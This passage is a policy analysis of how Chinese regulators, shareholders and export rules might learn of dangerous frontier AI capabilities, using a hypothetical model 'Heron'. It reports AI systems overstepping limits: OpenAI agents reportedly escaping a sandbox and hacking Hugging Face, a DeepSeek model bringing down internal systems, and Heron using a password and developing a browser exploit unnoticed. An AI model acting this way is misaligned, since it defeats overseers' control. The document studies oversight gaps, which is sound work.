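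### Golden shares and Party committees

The state has more formal rights inside the platform companies. A special management share, or "golden share", is a small stake, usually 1%, with unusual powers. Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013, and in 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt it, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). In 2016, China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

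| Company | Date | Holder of the 1% | Known rights or appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | Fund linked to the CAC | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions and financings |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | Fund linked to the CAC, with two other state groups | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief |
| Kuaishou, a video platform | 2022 | Beijing's state broadcaster | A new director with apparent ties to the broadcaster |
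| Alibaba | January 2023 | Fund linked to the CAC | A new director who shares a name with a CAC official |
| Tencent | October 2023 | Fund linked to the CAC | Unclear |

Each stake is in a Chinese operating unit, not the group's parent company. The state also has a second stake in Alibaba's business. The state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a unit of Alibaba's Youku video service and placed an executive on the board, according to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. Sayari's cases do not include Baidu or any of the independent developers.

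The ByteDance arrangement is the best documented because the Financial Times obtained the unit's charter and bylaws. The Irish Times carried its account as *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The state groups paid 2 million yuan and nominated Wu Shugang, former head of the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu has a say in strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and votes on the three top executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but no one can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, in effect the chief censor, without his approval. He can also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. The board meets at least once a quarter and whenever he asks.

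Through these powers, Wu would learn a good deal about the unit's spending and could veto who polices its content, but he would learn much less about ByteDance's AI models. The company says the unit holds the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and cannot see into ByteDance's global operations. The content safety committee comes closest to a safety body, but it deals with what people see on Chinese apps. The published terms do not give it the job of testing whether a model can write an exploit.

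The Communist Party also has committees inside large private companies. Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both the secretary of ByteDance's Party committee and its editor-in-chief, so at that time the Party's senior representative also held the post that Wu has to approve. It is harder to establish what these committees see. A secretary works inside the company and could hear about a worrying test result long before an outside shareholder would, but it is not publicly known whether any secretary has passed such a result on to the government.

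Party membership seems to be uncommon among the people who run the AI companies. WireScreen marks seven people as members on a list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. One is a chief executive, and the others are officials and laboratory directors. The count depends on how accurate and complete their public biographies are.

### State funds, contracts and computing power

Local governments often invest to bring business to their area. In March 2025 a fund backed by the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu. Zhipu said it would use the money to improve its models and serve companies in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. A few months earlier it had raised 3 billion yuan from investors including a state-backed body in Beijing's technology district. Such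 investors care about jobs and local customers, and have no obvious reason to ask about cyberattacks.

The wider support includes an $8.2 billion national fund for AI start-ups, vouchers that subsidise computing costs and a network that pools public and private data centres, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). RAND still judged in June 2025 that private companies drove most of the growth, and it criticised China for allocating AI chips inefficiently.

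The evidence that frontier labs depend on state contracts is weaker. RAND lists local government procurement as a support for drones and smart cities rather than for foundation models. State customers may matter a lot to a company like Zhipu, which sells to organisations, but hardly at all to one that earns its money from developers abroad. A government office that buys a chatbot also gets roughly the same access as any other customer, through either the ordinary interface or a private copy of a finished model.

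Publicly supported computing centres could give the state more useful information. By the estimates in the previous section, one of China's largest training runs would occupy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about two months, which a data centre's operator would almost certainly notice. If the operator told the government, officials would know that a large model was coming, possibly months before its release, but not what it could do. The big platform companies have their own data centres, so this method would work best for labs that rent.

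### What a shareholder could learn about a dangerous model

The rights described above are mostly rights to vote, appoint people, review content and receive financial information. None of the published terms entitles a shareholder to a model without safeguards, unreleased weights or the lab's test results.

In the Heron example, a director with Wu's powers might learn before March that the company was paying for a large training run. The director would hear about the browser attack only if managers put it in the board papers or someone knew to ask. The right to call a meeting at any time would be of little use until the director suspected something.

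A state shareholder could still help, for example by pressing the lab to bring in independent testers or to report serious incidents to the board. It usually wouldn't need a majority stake to do this, because the managers would want to stay on good terms with the government.

### Influence beyond the share register

Ownership percentages are arguably the wrong way to measure the state's influence. No private investor could have bought a say over ByteDance's chief censor for 2 million yuan. The state could get those terms because it also regulates the company. During its crackdown on technology companies in those years, it blocked the stock market listing of the financial company Ant and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers, as Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* recounts.

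Independent developers have faced the same kind of pressure. In March 2026 China's securities regulator said it had told some companies to dismantle their offshore holding structures. StepFun did so within weeks and Moonshot followed, although no government body has a reported controlling stake in either. Beijing is also tightening technology companies' access to American capital, according to Teleborsa's *Moonshot AI prepara l'IPO a Hong Kong* (2026). This should make Chinese state money more important to them. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a state that plans the energy supply and computing hubs, guarantees demand for Chinese chips and then lets companies compete. A lab that needs power, chips and permission to list its shares therefore has good reasons to please officials, even if the state owns no part of it.

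The founders have nevertheless kept a firm hold on their companies. The national fund once planned to lead DeepSeek's first round, but ended up with about 2% of it. It is unclear whether Liang or the fund cut the amount, so this alone doesn't prove that he turned the state down. The second round is better evidence of his control. Investors had almost no room to negotiate and received only limited information, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, and some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership.

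These two bodies of evidence are compatible. The state has succeeded in influencing where a company is registered, how it raises money and what appears on its apps, which officials can check from outside. Liang's advantage is over votes and information inside the company. China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan for its stake, and Liang still controls the stake's vote. Beijing could probably force DeepSeek to hand over its test results, but buying shares has not been an effective way to get them.

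## The state's powers to demand information and restrict the labs

Even if the Chinese state can't get a lab's test results by buying shares in it, it may still be able to demand them by law. Several agencies have such powers, although lawmakers wrote most of them to deal with spying, data leaks and hacked networks. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 deal directly with frontier models.

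### The intelligence and data laws

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes the broadest duty. Every organisation and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep secret what they learn about it. The MSS and the intelligence arms of the police and the army can all rely on this duty. The article sets no threshold for requests and does not list the documents they can cover, so an officer could ask for an incident log, a copy of the weights or an interview with an engineer.

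People have argued for years about how far the duty extends, mostly about Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. American officials cite the law as proof that any Chinese company must hand over whatever the security services want. Huawei says the law doesn't oblige it to put back doors in its equipment. The narrower reading rests on the words "in accordance with the law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. This argument matters less for a lab's safety records, because they are in China and concern the lab's own product, and a lab that depends on officials' goodwill is unlikely to contest a request for them.

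Under Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, the police and state security agencies may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict approval procedures", and the company must cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information, which would cover test results and incident logs, and probably model weights.

Neither law is publicly known to have been used to obtain an AI lab's safety records. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the lab would have to keep an intelligence request secret. The larger limitation is that an official has to know what to ask for. In the Heron example, an officer who heard a rumour about the browser attack in March could get deeper access than CAISI has ever had to a Chinese model, but an officer who hadn't heard it would have no reason to ask.

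### Reporting incidents

Under the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025, a company must report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't have to tell the public, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either.

Colville compares this with an incident at OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and hacked into Hugging Face. The public heard about it from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account. He argues that in China, neither the developer nor the victim would be as reliable a source for the public, because the rules direct reports of serious incidents to the authorities. If labs follow the rules, this reporting is one of the few ways Chinese officials could know more about a dangerous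 model than outsiders.

But the duty applies only to serious incidents. Heron's use of a password in April, which broke nothing and harmed no outsider, would probably not qualify. DeepSeek has disclosed a real case that is harder to classify, in which one of its models brought down internal systems. It isn't publicly known whether the company reported this to the government. The measures also don't cover an ability that a model hasn't yet used, such as Heron's browser attack.

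### Z.ai's withdrawn ledger

China also regulates what people do with the software flaws they find. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in their own products to MIIT within two days, and limit what anyone who finds a flaw may publish or send abroad. Later that year, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, in a case unrelated to Alibaba's AI models. One of Alibaba's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the company had not promptly told the ministry.

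These rules now matter for AI because models have become good at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai built a public ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said it listed only those that were already public. According to Colville, Z.ai later removed the ledger and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. He takes this as a sign that such disclosures depend on what the government allows. That is plausible, but Z.ai may have acted out of caution, without being ordered to.

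The ledger also contained evidence of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, since a long list of real flaws it had found would show something that a benchmark score can't. If Z.ai sends its findings to the state first, officials could infer from a sudden jump in the number or severity of the flaws that a model has improved, though perhaps well after Z.ai had started using it.

### Travel limits and informal guidance

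Much of the pressure on Chinese companies isn't written in published rules, and the evidence for it is uneven. Travel limits, for example, have been reported but not officially confirmed. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits could keep secrets and skilled people in the country, but officials wouldn't learn anything about a model from them.

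Officials have also reportedly discussed keeping AI technology and start-ups out of Western hands. The commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which cites two people involved. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* relays a Reuters report that officials considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund start-ups.

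Officials have confirmed some of their guidance. The securities regulator has acknowledged its instructions on offshore structures, and the commerce ministry says it consulted major companies before proposing its export controls. Chinese regulators also often summon managers for talks. A summons about a model's test results would be hard for outsiders to detect unless the regulator or the lab announced it.

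### The reversal of Meta's Manus purchase

In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, China's commerce ministry reviewed the purchase, the NDRC then led a security review, and the deal had to be undone. The case showed that a company with Chinese roots could not escape Beijing's authority by moving its headquarters.

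Beijing used its powers over investment to block a deal by Meta. The proposed export controls would give it a second way to block such a deal, by requiring a licence when restricted technology comes under foreign control. The rule could apply even if no code crossed a border. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists the treatment of minority investments among the open questions.

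The dispute over Manus was about who would own the company. The published accounts of the reviews don't mention any test of what the company's agents could do.

### Announcement 48 and the interim registration

The commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. It also created a temporary registration duty for the same technologies, which began that day and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

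A company must register before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licenses the technology for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control while holding the technology
- makes any other kind of export that the ministry later specifies.

Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October also count. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's explanation in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry says it wants to understand demand for these exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim registration system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

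Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the system and completed the procedures for open release and use abroad. The law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that registration is not a licence, although The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described the companies' registration as approval. The social media account didn't identify any model versions or destination countries, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026).

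MiniMax confirmed its registration and said the registration covered some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore learned of at least one model before its release. The registration form has fields for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected value. None of the published descriptions mentions a field for safety test results.

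### What the draft would prohibit or restrict

Of the 23 AI entries, six are prohibited technologies, which no one could export, and 17 are restricted technologies, which would need an export licence. The table groups them based on the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of frontier models |
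| Hacking | Writing malicious code that adapts to evade detection | Finding software vulnerabilities |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Advanced planning, tool use and cooperation between agents |
| Synthetic media | Accurate verification tools for risks from cross-border data | Other very accurate detection tools; hiding information in images and video |
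| Voice and language | None | Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Hardware | None | Design of some AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Most entries also have technical thresholds. For malicious code, these include success rates at writing and running the code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating, according to Colville. These thresholds are the closest the draft comes to a dangerous-capability evaluation, since a lab would have to test its model to know whether it crossed them.

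The first row extends China's data rules to models. Core data is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order, and important data is one level below it. A lab that trained a model on important data would need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if the data never left China. JT&N describes two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided the lab takes safety measures, the model doesn't reproduce the important data and that data hasn't substantially improved research in a core technology.

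### Kimi K3 and the three frontier tests

The "core technology" of a frontier model includes its weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training or use. The draft restricts all of these if the model meets any of three criteria. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how the criteria work.

The first test is whether training took at least 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 almost certainly took fewer, like every other Chinese model released by mid-October.

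The second is whether the model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to AKE's *China* (2026).

The third is whether the model is in the global top ten at the time of export. Independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among model families on several combined benchmarks when it came out, according to AKE, so it would have met this condition then. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, so in theory a lab could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. The draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count.

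Kimi K3 therefore passes two tests, and either one is enough. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, including the model's published weights. Moonshot would need a licence only for the parts it has kept private, such as its training code. ChinaTalk points out that this gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Once they are final, a lab could also keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters, although the model might still need a licence if it ranked highly enough.

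The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a more practical case because Moonshot released its weights in early November, after the registration duty took effect. If the model is as large as Kimi K3, Moonshot should have told the ministry about it before the release.

### Automatic licences and other ways to export

Open release of a restricted technology would qualify for an "automatic licence", which the ministry describes as permission to export almost as soon as the company reports. China has no existing procedure for issuing these licences for technology. It has issued them for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days, according to Colville. He expects the ministry to watch open releases without obstructing them, but notes that the ministry severely disrupted rare earth supplies in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

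He uses DeepInfer to show how broad the draft is. DeepSeek published this software, which makes models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement. It supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, so it could count as core technology of a top-ten model even though it isn't a model itself.

A Chinese company would need no licence to offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology stays in China. It would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, and could qualify for an automatic licence to install it on its own cloud abroad. A foreign institute could therefore safety-test a closed Chinese model through its ordinary interface, but if the lab sent it the weights before release, that would probably count as an export.

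Public comments closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that the registration duty was in force but that the range of covered technologies and activities was unsettled. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reports that the ministry has since announced controls on some legged robots and their software. The ministry had not published a final AI catalogue by early December.

### The ministry's reasons and its critics

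The ministry's main stated reason is safety. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry wants to stop malicious groups from using AI against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and to keep AI under human control. The ministry also says that it wants to encourage open-source work, that most AI technology will remain free to export, and that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

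Critics see the draft as a source of leverage. A commentary in The Indian Express by a fellow at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, points out that the draft restricts chip designs and large computing clusters, which carry no obvious misuse risk. The draft's top-ten test also covers successful models whether or not they are dangerous. Foreigners can keep using Chinese models as a service, which leaves them dependent on a Chinese company, but the weights that would make them independent need a licence. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

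The entries on malicious code fit the ministry's explanation well, and most of the others fit the critics' better. Chinese officials may not see a conflict between the two explanations. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. By that reasoning, keeping a valuable chip design in China also protects national security.

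### Safety knowledge and control over movement

Travel limits, the Manus reversal and the licensing rules control where people, companies and technology go. Officials are more likely to learn about a model's dangers through the incident and vulnerability rules, although these apply only after something has gone wrong or the model has found a flaw. Officials could get the most detail through the intelligence and data laws, but only if they already have a reason to ask.

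The registration duty controls exports, and the commerce ministry can also learn from it that a new model exists and who will receive it, possibly before release. But the duty doesn't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use, so Heron could stay on the lab's network from March onwards without the lab having to register it. The top-ten test relies on rankings that other people publish, and companies judge for themselves whether their models meet the malicious-code thresholds. The ministry could check that judgement by testing the model or asking for the lab's results, but the announced procedure doesn't include either step.

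The draft export ban may still be making models less dangerous. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* found that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at offensive hacking and better at cyber defence. Alibaba also released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

The timing suggests that the draft was not the labs' only reason for limiting their models' hacking skills. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the announcement, so it had probably decided to limit the model's skills before then. It may have known that the draft was coming, since officials had been working on the revision since the first half of the year and lawyers had seen a draft months before, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The labs also had another reason to act, because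 hackers were already using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the prospect of a ban did persuade the labs, the ministry changed what the models can do without having to measure their abilities.

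## The tests a model must pass before public release in China

The CAC comes closer than the commerce ministry to finding out how dangerous a model is, because its filing process lets officials use the model before the Chinese public does. But the tests mostly cover political and social content and would probably miss Heron's browser attack.

### The legal basis

The filing requirement is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, these services include ordinary public chatbots and image generators.

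Article 17 refers to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. That regulation gives a company ten working days from the start of a service to file, so the law, read literally, lets a company launch before it files.

Regulators have built a much stricter process on this text. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, draws on interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Companies still complete the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For public generative AI, the authorities then start a second procedure in which they test the model. Regulators have no separate name for this procedure, and its rules were poorly formalised and kept changing. One lawyer said that practice had come first and that formal law might follow.

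### Heron's route through the filing

If the lab wants to offer Heron in a public chat app in July, it starts in the spring by running its own tests on the model and preparing the documents. According to Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a filing usually has to explain where the model came from, what data the lab trained it on, what the service can do, and how the lab controls content and other risks.

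The lab applies through the CAC's local office and gives provincial officials test accounts so they can question Heron before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other institutions, though it is not known which ones. If the officials dislike the answers, the lab adjusts Heron and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The filing is complete when the central CAC accepts it. The app must then display the model's name and filing number.

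Labs have not had to hand over model weights. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that labs give the CAC accounts and access through a programming interface. Officials therefore have roughly the same access as a customer, which isn't enough to find the limit of Heron's abilities. The published descriptions of the documents don't mention incidents during internal use, so the lab could probably complete the filing without reporting what Heron did with the password in April.

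A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed the filing only has to register the app with the local CAC office. By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted 1,245 filings and 955 of these registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Six months earlier the totals were 868 and 530. In September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, about two a day. Qian's registry study found that most filings have nothing to do with the frontier, and the number of filings favours tests that officials can apply to any chatbot.

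### What the national standard requires

The lab's own assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). TC260 managed the drafting, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax took part. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but officials use it to support the filing, so a lab that ignored it would probably struggle to pass.

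The lab builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and checks the model's answers.

| Test | Size of the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
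| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Heron could therefore pass even if it gave 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and answered 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

The model should answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a lab can't pass by making its model refuse all sensitive topics. The content test applies to the model's output before any filter has changed it. The lab therefore tests the model more directly than a customer can, though Heron's trained-in refusals are still in place.

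Similar rules apply to training data. A lab may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The lab also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. It updates this list weekly and the question banks monthly.

The lab writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods, but the CAC does not publish the questions its own testers ask.

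Passing the filing doesn't guarantee that a company meets the standard. In December 2026 the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of models and services that had already filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to a supplier and knew nothing about either. The standard requires these workers to be trained and assessed, and the usual check is to read the company's records.

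### The share of political and social questions

The standard sets a minimum number of content questions for each of its 31 risks.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
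| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The "core values" group includes subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 1,130 are compulsory, and 850 of those (75%) cover core values or discrimination. The lab can divide the other 870 questions as it likes. The bank of questions that the model should refuse has to cover only the core values and discrimination groups.

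The 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a model acting outside human control. Some dangerous requests would fit under broader headings. A question about making a bomb could count as terrorism or as a danger to people's health, and malicious code could count as "other content prohibited by laws". But these questions test only whether the model gives a forbidden answer, so a very capable model gets a perfect score if it refuses reliably.

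The standard's computer security rules require labs to audit their code, look for backdoors in the model and watch for users who try to manipulate it. These rules protect the model from attackers, but they don't test how well the model could attack someone else. TC260 addresses more of these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and has no pass marks.

The companies' priorities follow the tests. Sheehan says they spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on content. In December, according to Lianhe Zaobao, the police cyber bureau complained that most operators still concentrate on making models "say fewer wrong things" and have little verifiable control over how outputs and data are used.

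### What a sample of 1,000 can find

Suppose Heron gives a dangerous answer at random, once in every 10,000 responses. Each response then has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless, and the chance that 1,000 responses are all harmless is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%. So a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous answer, and a sample of 300 has a 3% chance. The lab would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

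An app that gave 10 million responses a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous ones. Even if the sample caught one, Heron would still pass, because the pass mark allows 100 bad answers.

A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to estimate how often a chatbot says something improper. If 8% of Heron's answers broke the rules, the estimate would usually fall between 6% and 10%. That is accurate enough for a regulator concerned with typical answers, but it is of little use for finding a rare answer that could do great harm.

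The 10% is generous because it assumes that the sample resembles what users will ask, but the lab draws the sample from its own bank. If no question in the bank asks Heron to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, the chance of discovering that it can is zero, however large the sample. Single questions are also a poor test of this ability, because building an exploit takes many steps with software tools, as in the exploit tasks that CAISI gave GLM-5.2.

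### Models and versions outside the filing

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. An AI tool for a company's own employees is also normally exempt, according to Zhu and Lü. Heron is therefore outside the rules from March until its launch in July, and the lab doesn't have to file at all if it never launches the model.

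It is less clear whether the requirements cover services sold only to businesses. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and may include some products meant only for companies. Baidu registered its ERNIE model twice in the older algorithm registry, once for its consumer app and website and once for its products for business customers. A lab that sells Heron only to businesses couldn't safely assume it is exempt.

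The treatment of new versions leaves a larger gap. The standard calls for a lab to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, though labs update their models far more often than that. Labs may tell officials about new versions informally, or the CAC may count only changes to the published details, but there is little public evidence that a much stronger successor has to go through the tests again. There is also no fixed threshold beyond which fine-tuning a model requires a new filing.

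The lab could avoid the filing by publishing Heron's weights directly, provided it offered no Heron service to the Chinese public. This reading relies on the standard's definition of a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface. Uploading weights to Hugging Face doesn't meet that definition. If another company downloaded the unfiled model and ran it as a public service in China, that company would normally have to file, not the lab. The frontier labs usually run public services too, so the CAC already has a relationship with them.

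The CAC enforces the rules against services it can see. In April 2026 it began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to file was one of the first targets. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products for various violations, according to Zhu and Lü. A model that runs only on a lab's own network would be much harder to find this way.

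### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing gives the CAC. Angela Huyue Zhang, in a passage that Bit Wise quotes, cited lawyers who observed that many AI companies no longer need a licence and merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which would let the CAC keep a dangerous model off the market.

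The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports Sheehan's account over Zhang's, at least for companies that train their own models. The lawyers described repeated testing before acceptance, and Sheehan recalls companies holding back releases for three to six months in 2023. Zhang's description fits companies that build apps on someone else's filed model, though it's unclear from the quoted passage which companies she meant.

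Sheehan has since moved some way towards Zhang's position. In July 2026 he said that approval was essentially a licence at first but had become more like registration. Companies still have to run and submit a burdensome set of tests, but they no longer face "a hard no on model releases". The police cyber bureau calls the filing an admission procedure and warns that it is not proof of safety.

The filing probably works as a licence for a lab's first public service and more like registration for later versions. If so, the CAC has already used its strongest power over the established labs, which launched their first services years ago. It could still refuse a new filing or order an app offline, but it would need to know that something was wrong with the model.

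### Adding cyber risk to the filing

According to Sheehan, the filing's tests did not include cyber in July 2026. He reported an early sign of change, however, when MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code as part of the CAC's campaign on AI applications. The evidence is thin because he mentions this only briefly and doesn't explain how officials found the problem or what MiniMax changed. Still, it suggests that the CAC is willing to use its existing powers against a danger not listed in the standard.

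Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the filing. The easiest way would be to add requests for malicious code to the questions a model should refuse. Officials could run these tests with the accounts they already get, and the tests would suit safeguards like MiniMax's. But they would show only whether Heron refuses to help, which matters little once anyone can download its weights.

Measuring what Heron can do would require a cyber range or something like ExploitBench, a version of the model without safeguards, and skilled staff. None of these appears in the published accounts of the filing. The CAC could order a lab to supply the model, but finding people to test it well would take longer.

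### The July 2026 talks

Officials were considering broader changes that summer, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how good a model could be at finding software flaws and Washington had restricted access to it. Huang and Li of The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discussing a stricter pre-release review with Chinese labs. If the review found sensitive technology in a model, officials could make the lab delay the release or restrict access for some users, such as foreign organisations. People familiar with the talks said they were at an early stage.

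*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also covered foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The possible limits covered both open and closed models, but might apply only to future models.

A roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme in May. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Labs either could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly or could offer them only within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The scheme was advice from scholars, but if adopted, it would close the gap for models whose weights labs publish directly.

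Sources for both newspapers described worries about misuse and about technology leaking abroad. A review designed to protect trade secrets would check for valuable methods, so it could pass a dangerous model that used no new ones.

### Forecasts of a staged release

Sheehan and Kevin Xu of the newsletter Interconnected expect Beijing to slow the release of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Sheehan expects a staged release like Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix flaws in their own systems. He expects government bodies to get the Chinese model first, then selected companies, then everyone else, possibly ending with open weights. Xu expects banks, other regulated industries and public infrastructure to patch their systems before a general release, but is less sure that China would copy Glasswing itself.

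Their main argument is that China already has a procedure. A lab knows that it must deal with the CAC before launching a service, whereas American officials spent months working out who was in charge. This is an advantage, but the July talks that Reuters described weaken the argument somewhat. The commerce ministry led them and the state planning agency attended, so China also has several bodies that could claim responsibility for the problem.

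Four members of ChinaTalk's staff gave their own estimates in an article also called *China's Mythos Moment*. Three put the chance of a staged release at 45% to 65%, and the chance of a release with little intervention at 20% to 45%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought it most likely, at 45%, that the model would stay inside the labs and the government. These are informal guesses, but their range shows that the existing rules do little to settle how the model would be released.

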